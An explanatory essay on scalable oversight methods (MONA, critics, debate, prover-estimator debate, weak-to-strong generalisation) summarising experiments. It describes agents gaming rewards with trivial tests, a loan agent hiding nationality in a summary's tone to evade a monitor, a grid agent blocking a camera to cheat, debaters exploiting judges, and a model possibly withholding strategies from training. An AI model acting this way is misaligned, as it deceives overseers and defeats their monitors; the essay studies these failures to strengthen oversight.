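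Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge grades the tests, and the program's reward is the share of those tests that it passes.

| The agent's choice | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Good tests | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The judge scores the good tests 1.0 and the trivial tests 0.8, but the agent's program fails half of the good tests, while any program can pass the trivial ones. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the later reward for passing to the judge's score, so the trivial tests earn more in total (1.8 against 1.5). Step-by-step training rewards the tests using only the judge's score, so it favours the good ones. The agent still gets a reward for its program and can learn to write better programs, but that reward no longer affects how it writes tests.

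A smaller discount factor γ has a similar effect. Writing trivial tests earns more total discounted reward only if 0.8 + γ > 1.0 + 0.5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.4. MONA sets γ to zero and relies on the judge to supply whatever foresight is lost.

MONA earns a total measured reward of 1.5, against 1.8 for the other method. A developer who chose between them by measured reward would reject MONA, even though it is the one that produces useful tests.

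MONA also depends on the judge grading the first step correctly. If the judge gave trivial tests 1.0 because they looked tidier, and gave good tests 0.9, both methods would teach the agent to write trivial tests.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried a real version of the two-step case. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem. A second model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Across ten runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but programs that did worse on separate tests the agent never saw. The agents trained this way had learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Agents trained with MONA did better on the hidden tests, although they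 had received exactly the same grades for each step.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an "incorrect solution". They believe this affected the agent's learning in subtle ways, so the size of the difference may not be the same for other agents.

In the second experiment, a Gemini agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could not get a perfect score.

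Over five runs, the agents with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using nationality, even though the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality labels sharply reduced the accuracy of these agents' decisions but did not affect the accuracy of the MONA agents, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

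The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, but the agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment is good evidence that a reward for outcomes can teach a hidden code, but weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause one.

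The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to push a block into a hole. It earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the task when it saw a block enter the hole, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The reward for the second block equalled the penalty for 100 steps, so it easily outweighed the extra steps needed. An agent that optimised only one step ahead, with good approval, never learned to block the camera. The further ahead the researchers let the agent plan, the more likely it was to cheat.

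They then added random errors to the approval. When the approval was poor, an agent that looked only one step ahead could fail at the task and need a longer planning horizon to succeed. Even when the errors were large, the agent did the task without cheating over a range of horizons. The researchers could find that range because they could see every cheat. On a task that is hard to supervise, a developer who lengthened the horizon to improve performance might not notice when the agent started to cheat.

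### When approval depends on outcomes

If a developer tries to improve the judge's forecasts by checking what each action leads to, outcomes can affect the reward again through the judge's approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan agent. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and that decision served as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

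Approval is safest when the judge asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This test is very restrictive because it excludes any plan the judge couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually recommend instead that the judge estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.

The judge could also ask a better forecaster, but that forecaster may predict the score rather than whether the step is good. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so give the cheat a high price. The judge would then approve the cheat without knowing why its price was high. If the judge instead watched the whole task in the real world before grading each step, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

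For the research agent, this means approving the choice of tests before anyone knows the results. Suppose the agent first decides how to test the next model and later writes a report. If reviewers approve reassuring reports more often, ordinary training can teach the agent to pick tests that the next model will pass. With MONA, the reviewer grades the test plan by whether its tests would reveal a dishonest model, and the later verdict on the report can't reinforce the choice of an easy test. Some scientific journals similarly accept studies based on their design, before the researchers collect any data.

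### What step-by-step approval costs

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Flattery is also a single-step hack, since one pleasing answer is enough, and so is the sentence in a safety report that draws too strong a conclusion from an honesty test. If the reviewer accepts that sentence, MONA will reward it just as ordinary training would.

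The developer therefore has to choose the length of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it the largest unit that the judge can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. If the developer treats the research agent's whole twelve-hour project as one step, MONA is the same as ordinary training on the final verdict. If the steps are very short, the reviewer has to grade hundreds of them, and may approve a series of individually reasonable steps that lead to a bad outcome. More capable agents can do more in a single step, so the safe length probably shrinks as they improve.

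MONA can also limit performance. A MONA agent can become better than people at a task, because a judge can often recognise a good step without being able to think of it. But the training doesn't reward strategies whose value nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, where the reward is exact, this restriction would only make the agent worse. On a task with a flawed outcome measure, it also excludes strategies that score well by exploiting the flaw, and the developer can't tell how much of what is excluded is exploitation and how much is good strategy.

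For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to start by improving the monitoring of ordinary agents rather than by using MONA. They also warned against making the monitor part of the reward. An agent that earns money by sending malicious code, for example, might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. Since then, agents have begun to do research whose results people struggle to judge, so the case for trying MONA is now stronger. But the published evidence for MONA still consists of two short tasks with a language model and a grid with two blocks.

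### Which reward to use

Developers should reward the outcome if the check measures nearly everything they want, the agent can't alter the check, and a failure during training does little harm. Proving a statement that experts have already finalized meets all these conditions. So does much ordinary programming, if the agent works on an isolated copy of the software and somebody else writes the tests. In these cases, using MONA would sacrifice useful discoveries for little extra safety.

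Developers should reward approved steps when the judge can evaluate each step and either the outcome measure misses something important or the outcome arrives only after the harm is done. Choosing tests for the next model is a good use of this method, because an expert can often say what a test would reveal before seeing its result. Many tasks need both kinds of reward. A research agent can be rewarded immediately for code that runs correctly, and also for a reviewer's approval of the experiment that uses the code, as long as the approval doesn't depend on the experiment's results.

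Neither reward works if the outcome check is unreliable and the judge also makes systematic mistakes about individual steps. This is currently true of the conclusion of a safety report. Until developers have a better judge for the conclusion, they shouldn't train the agent on verdicts about it, even if they train it on the steps that lead to the conclusion.

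## Helping people judge: critics, decomposition and debate

If a developer has no one who can reliably judge a safety report's conclusion, it can try giving the reviewer help. One model could list the report's flaws, several models could answer smaller questions that the conclusion depends on, or two models could argue for and against the conclusion. These are the main methods of scalable oversight, and most assume that judging an answer, at least with help, is easier than producing it.

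### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that people can compare smartphones they could never build, football fans can tell who is winning, and companies assess employees in far less time than the work takes. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes perhaps twelve, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

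That figure is good evidence that judging takes little effort, but weaker evidence that the judgements are right. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and two committees that missed the same flaws would agree even more often. Leike claims only that the result holds for writing papers that NeurIPS accepts, which may differ from advancing knowledge.

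Leike also lists exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine. Shops sell many useless nutritional supplements because buyers would need a laboratory to test them. If a program might contain hidden malicious code, a reviewer can't safely run it, and writing a new program could be easier than finding the flaw. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to judge than to do.

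John Wentworth takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, a chair and desk may hold someone's neck at a slightly wrong angle and make it sore hours later. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem.

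Some readers replied that this shows only that judging is hard, and that it can still be easier than doing. For example, someone who can't spot every fault in a chair would still struggle to build a better one. Wentworth answers that one property people can't verify is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it. Leike argues that if nobody could judge alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it, though this doesn't make the research any easier to judge.

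Leike and Wentworth can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different claims. To confirm a report that a model is safe, a reviewer would have to check that the model wouldn't do serious harm in any situation. A claim that the report has a particular flaw is much easier to check, because the reviewer knows where to look. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has found. Leike's assumption is therefore most plausible when somebody can point to the flaw, and Wentworth's objection is strongest when nobody knows which property matters.

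### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output. The research agent writes a report, the critic lists possible flaws with evidence, and the reviewer checks that list before approving or rejecting the report. If the developer also trains the critic, the critic can earn reward for each flaw the reviewer confirms.

Using a critic to help a reviewer works if the critic reports the faults it can detect and the reviewer can tell real faults from invented ones. A critic rewarded for convincing the reviewer may learn to invent plausible faults, just as the agent may learn to write convincing errors.

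Even an imperfect critic could help a lot. In the earlier hypothetical example, 10% of reports were convincingly wrong before training, and only 29% were correct after heavy training (b = 40). Suppose a critic exposes nine-tenths of the convincing errors, so that the judge approves those only 10% of the time, but always misses the other tenth. About 80% of reports would then be correct at b = 40. With more training, wrong reports would still outnumber correct ones, but at about b = 68 instead of 22, because training would favour the errors that the critic misses.

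Leike describes early work at OpenAI in which critiques from a model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people, so the result is only weak evidence that critiques would help with research that people struggle to judge. The same project compared the flaws a model could detect with those it mentioned when asked for a critique. The difference was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models grew. In later work, critics also helped people find faults in code, though they sometimes reported faults that weren't there.

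*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is a more recent test, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. One model, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. A critic, based on the same model, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

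Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1. For "wrong" verdicts, F1 combines the share that are justified with the share of wrong solutions that the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for "right" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
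| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though the first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three, it reduced the false approval rate by 7.3 to 10 points without making the judge reject many more correct solutions. Reducing false approvals is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the agent to repeat it.

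A stronger critic doesn't always help the judge. Qwen3.5-35B is much better at solving the problems than Qwen3-4B, but its critiques didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the unsuccessful ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once they had a critique.

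Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. Developers can still use the result as a test by measuring both conditions on problems with known answers before they rely on a critic. The result also suggests starting with a single critique, which provided most of the benefit, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the models against the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critics would stay useful once an agent had learned which flaws they miss.

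### Breaking the task into parts

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. In this method, agents trained earlier help people judge the next ones. To train an agent that writes safety reports, a developer might first train one helper to check statistics and another to find ways that a model could recognise a test, two tasks that people can judge fairly well. These helpers would help people judge an agent that designs whole experiments, and that agent would then help them judge the one that writes safety reports.

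At every stage, judging the new agent's work must be easier for people and their helpers than producing it is for the agent. The helpers must also be reliable, because their mistakes affect the next agent's reward. If each of five stages independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the whole chain has only about a 77% chance of being sound.

The method also fails when an agent can't explain the knowledge behind its answer. Suppose a model uses its extremely good predictions of biological processes to design a drug. Equally capable helpers might be unable to tell people whether the drug is safe, and clinical trials could miss side effects that take years to appear. Leike would have the helper point out the lack of evidence, and people would then reject the answer. The developer would lose some correct answers this way, and Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial. For the safety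 report the loss is reasonable, since rejecting an unexplained but correct verdict only delays a release.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of a model and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. The person uses the improved model to answer the parts of a larger question, and the process repeats.

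A model could learn to add up a long list this way. At first it can only read single numbers. A person asks it for two numbers, adds them, and trains the model to give the sum of any pair. The person then asks it for the sums of two pairs, adds those, and trains the model to give the sum of any four numbers. After ten rounds the model can add up 1,024 numbers, although the person has never added more than two at a time.

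This works only if hard questions can be divided into parts that people can handle separately, and if the trained model closely reproduces the combined answers. Small errors build up. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, all of them are right only about 36% of the time.

Amplification in this form relies much less on judging being easier than doing, because the model learns by imitating the combined answer instead of earning reward for its own. It therefore also doesn't benefit when judging is easier. Wentworth's objection applies here too, because a person who doesn't know which properties matter may never ask about them, however many assistants can answer.

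### How debate works on a sum of 1,024 numbers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, a judge decides which is right, and the winner earns the reward. The models can keep narrowing the dispute, so the judge only has to settle a small part of it.

Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,200, but one model claims that the total is 51,207. An honest opponent says 51,200. The judge could add up the whole list, but the debate makes this unnecessary:

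1. Each model states the sum of the first half of the list and the sum of the second half. The judge checks that each model's two figures add up to its total.
2. The dishonest model says 25,600 and 25,607, while the honest one says 25,600 twice. They disagree only about the second half, so the debate continues there.
3. The models split those 512 numbers in two and do the same again.
4. After ten splits, a single number is left. The dishonest model says it is 57 and the honest one says 50.
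5. The judge looks up that number in the list, finds 50, and rewards the honest model.

A wrong total can't be the sum of two correct halves, so at every stage the dishonest model must give a wrong figure for at least one half. The honest model can always move the debate to that half, until the remaining list is short enough for the judge to check. Each split doubles the length of list the judge can handle, so twenty splits are enough for just over a million numbers.

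*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how software review could work in a similar way. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the change.

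*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites the main mathematical result on how powerful debate can be in theory. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge can cross-examine them to test their answers for consistency, then a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide any question in the class NEXP. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In NEXP, a proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially longer than the question, so the judge could never read it.

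Real models have limited computing power, so an honest model may not always be able to find the error in a debate. In the sum example, the honest model can work out which half is wrong. If it had to choose at random each time, it would reach the one wrong number in only about one debate in 1,024.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit this limit by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard for either model. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

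Her example is a number x that is the product of two huge primes. Both models can use a fast statistical test to establish, almost beyond doubt, that x is not prime. The dishonest model argues that x is prime because no number in any of ten ranges divides it. One of those ranges must contain a divisor, but finding it could take more computing time than is available. The honest model can tell that the argument is wrong but can't identify which range contains a divisor, so it loses.

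Leike replies that people could learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. That solves the prime-number example, but a safety argument may have no equivalent test. A report might rest on a hundred plausible claims about how a model generalises, and a critic might have good reason to doubt its conclusion without being able to identify which claim is false.

One solution is for the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. An efficient honest debater can then always win. But the complete argument may be enormous, and the main advantage of narrowing the dispute was that nobody had to write it out.

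### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose different rules. One model, the prover, splits a claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and how likely they are to be true together, without having to find the false one.

The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks the estimator got wrong, and says whether that probability is too high or too low. It supports this with further subclaims, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains a reward proportional to the error, and if the error was in the other direction, it loses. At the last level, the human judge's answer replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover also tends to earn more at the start if its answer to the original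 question agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

In the prime-number example, the estimator is confident that x has a divisor but doesn't know where. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance. The prover will probably pick an empty range, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten more, the error falls to about one point. The prover can't find a large error to exploit, so hiding the divisor no longer wins the debate.

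Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that does well against it on average without using much more computing power than the prover. The second is that an honest prover can beat any estimator, provided the prover can answer all its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an s × ε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small number s. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

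Suppose 40 of 60 studies show that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies favour it. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. This argument has s = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study can overturn the conclusion at most 20% of the time. If the conclusion instead required all 60 studies to be right, s would be 60. A 1.7% chance of error in each study could then make the conclusion always wrong, if exactly one study failed every time.

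Stability also affects how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a model that picked subclaims at random might need about 100,000 debates to find one error. With s = 4, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that the model would get a useful training signal after roughly 4⁵ = 1,024 debates, ignoring constant factors.

If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting incorrect ones, but it could exclude a lot of useful work. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest checking proofs in Lean and using debate for conclusions based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

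An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. The corrected theorem concerns average results and doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about every question. It also assumes that training finds close to the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch how a developer might justify using a system trained by debate, warn that a model could avoid trying a good strategy so that training never reinforces it.

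### Experiments with and without an information gap

In many experiments, debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate usually helped in that setting, according to Buhl and colleagues. Two debaters can quote different parts of the passage, so the judge learns more than it would from one debater. This setup is a fair model of a reviewer who hasn't read the research agent's logs, but it tests whether debate brings out evidence more than whether debate helps people reason about evidence they already have. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage too, and results were weak or mixed in other experiments where the debaters had little or no extra information.

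The results with critics described above belong to the second group, since the judges saw the whole problem. So does *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which involved 507 people in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with privileged access to the answers, debated little-known developments in science and technology, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

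| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The first gain is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is smaller than it looks. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, so a debate that only made everyone doubt their first answer and guess would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. After the debate, people still chose the false statement 42% of the time, which is better than the 51% after consultancy but far too high for a reward that has to be reliable over thousands of reports.

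Carro and colleagues interpret the result on related questions as evidence that the benefit carries over to other parts of a topic. But they report a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily explain the difference. Weighted voting produced the best result for people, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even with more judges.

When panels of similar model judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied panels, the reverse was true. A developer who wants several opinions on a safety report should therefore choose reviewers with different backgrounds and collect their independent verdicts before they talk.

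None of these experiments trained the debaters to persuade the judges, but using the judges' verdicts as the reward would. Carro and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 that did use debate in training. In one, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. This second study is the most relevant encouraging result, though it doesn't show that people could supervise research this way.

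In the theory of recursive debate, models narrow a dispute over many rounds until the judge has one simple fact to check. But the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments were short exchanges of speeches, and the judge still had to decide the original question. Their modest results are therefore weak evidence against recursive debate, and no evidence that it would work.

### Subquestions that still need judgement

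A debate about a safety report may end with a question that leaves much more room for disagreement than looking up a number in a list. For example, the judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the judge gets this wrong, every argument that relies on the experiment is affected.

Debate and the related methods usually assume that one person can answer each final subquestion correctly. If judges make systematic mistakes, the dishonest debater can win by steering every dispute towards the kind of question they get wrong. A judge who is right about 95% of possible subquestions could then be wrong about most of the ones debaters choose.

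Splitting up the task is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. In fields where experts know the answer, people can test whether splitting helps by comparing how well non-experts judge the whole problem and its parts.

### Ten reports with one shared assumption

A reviewer can judge every part correctly and still combine the answers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how language models behave, and an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

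Invented figures can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose that, before seeing any reports, a developer thinks the next model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten reports each describe a different test. A safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, so a pass favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is then about 0.002%.

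Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false. For example, the tests might assume that the model can't recognise them. If the assumption is false, an unsafe model also passes each test 90% of the time. The probabilities of ten passes are:

safe model: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

unsafe model: 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.070

The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 0.070 ÷ (0.070 + 0.349), or about 17%. This is roughly ten thousand times the first estimate, although the developer has the same ten reports.

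| Tests passed | Chance of "unsafe" if the tests are independent | Chance of "unsafe" with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |

After about five passes, more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence that the model is safe. Those passes have nearly ruled out an unsafe model that the tests can detect, so the remaining risk comes mainly from one that they can't. Even after a thousand more passes, the chance that the model is unsafe would still be about one in six. People could be more tempted to overestimate this evidence if a research agent produced hundreds of reports that passed, because the evidence would look overwhelming.

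An eleventh test that doesn't depend on the assumption would help much more. If passing it also favours "safe" by 3 to 1, a pass reduces the chance of "unsafe" from 17% to about 6%. Investigating the assumption could help even more. If this reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the chance of "unsafe" would fall to about 2%.

Finding every shared assumption is harder in a real body of research. The agents that write the reports may have the same training and faults, and the people who review the reports may share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of reports can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. New abilities can also change these relationships suddenly. If the next model learns to influence its own training, every report that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

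Prover-estimator debate can represent some of this, because the estimator's probabilities can reflect that several subclaims are likely to fail together. But the effort allowed in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten reports, that factor is about a billion. The protocol also needs a fixed rule for turning yes-or-no answers into a conclusion, and nobody has such a rule for a safety assessment that weighs uncertain evidence. Stability limits how far small errors can spread, but if there is a 20% chance that all the evidence is wrong together, the conclusion can still be wrong 20% of the time.

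Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases. Some of these engineers propose drawing the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection showed. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the developer would score the studies by how well it did. People could then read everything the assessment relies on. They would still have to estimate how likely a shared assumption is to be false, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If the chance were 50% rather than 20%, the same ten passes would leave a one in three chance that the model is unsafe.

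## Relying on what the agent learned from tasks people can judge

If nobody can reliably judge the conclusion of a safety report, even with help from critics or a debate, a developer can leave that conclusion out of training. The research agent would earn reward only for work that people can judge reliably, such as fixing an experiment's code or predicting the result of a test. Afterwards the developer would ask it whether the next model is safe, and would have to trust that what it had learned from those tasks carries over to that question.

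The plan assumes that the agent already has most of the knowledge it needs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to use what it knows, which should be easier than teaching it something new.

Researchers test this idea in two ways. In easy-to-hard experiments, a model trains on correct answers to easy questions and then attempts hard ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model trains on the flawed answers of a weaker supervisor, and researchers check whether it outperforms the supervisor.

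### Can a student outperform its supervisor?

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers, and called that copy's accuracy the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

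share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 74% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 14 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered 70% of the gap. If the ceiling were 95%, the same student would have recovered only 40%.

On a task beyond human ability, nobody has the correct answers needed to find the ceiling or to measure the accuracy of the supervisor and the student. The developer can measure only how often the two agree, which is weak evidence of the student's accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student agrees with it 70% of the time. The student could be right anywhere from 30% of the time, if every disagreement is a new mistake, to 90%, if every disagreement corrects one of the supervisor's mistakes.

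Burns and colleagues could calculate the share because their tasks had known answers. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was close to the student in size |
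| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The weakest result is for predicting people's preferences. Reward models are trained to do this, so it is the task closest to judging an agent's work.

A student can more easily outperform a supervisor whose mistakes are random, because it can't learn to predict those mistakes from the examples. If a reviewer always overlooks the same fault, the student can learn to overlook it too.

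Burns and colleagues tried to discourage imitation by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also relies on the student's predictions being right, which a developer would want to check on a harder task.

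Imitation was still a problem on the preference task. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. A future model will have been trained on a lot of text about how people think, so human mistakes may be easy for it to copy. The students' training data also included human work of the standard needed in the experiment, whereas no such data exists for superhuman work.

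A developer could try to keep the gap in ability small by having each model supervise one only slightly stronger. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, this helped with chess, helped a little with language tasks and did not help with preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger gains when the supervisor is close in size to the model it supervises.

### AI agents research the method themselves

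The share recovered is a single number that a computer can calculate, so agents can search for better methods without a person grading their ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Each agent had its own isolated computer and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned the share recovered.

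Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, which recovered 78%, uses the supervisor's confidence and the reply the student preferred before training to estimate how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong. It combines the supervisor's label and the student's preference into a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then repeats the process using the improved student's preferences.

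The 97% is probably too high an estimate of how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the best method was applied to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and made the student worse at coding.

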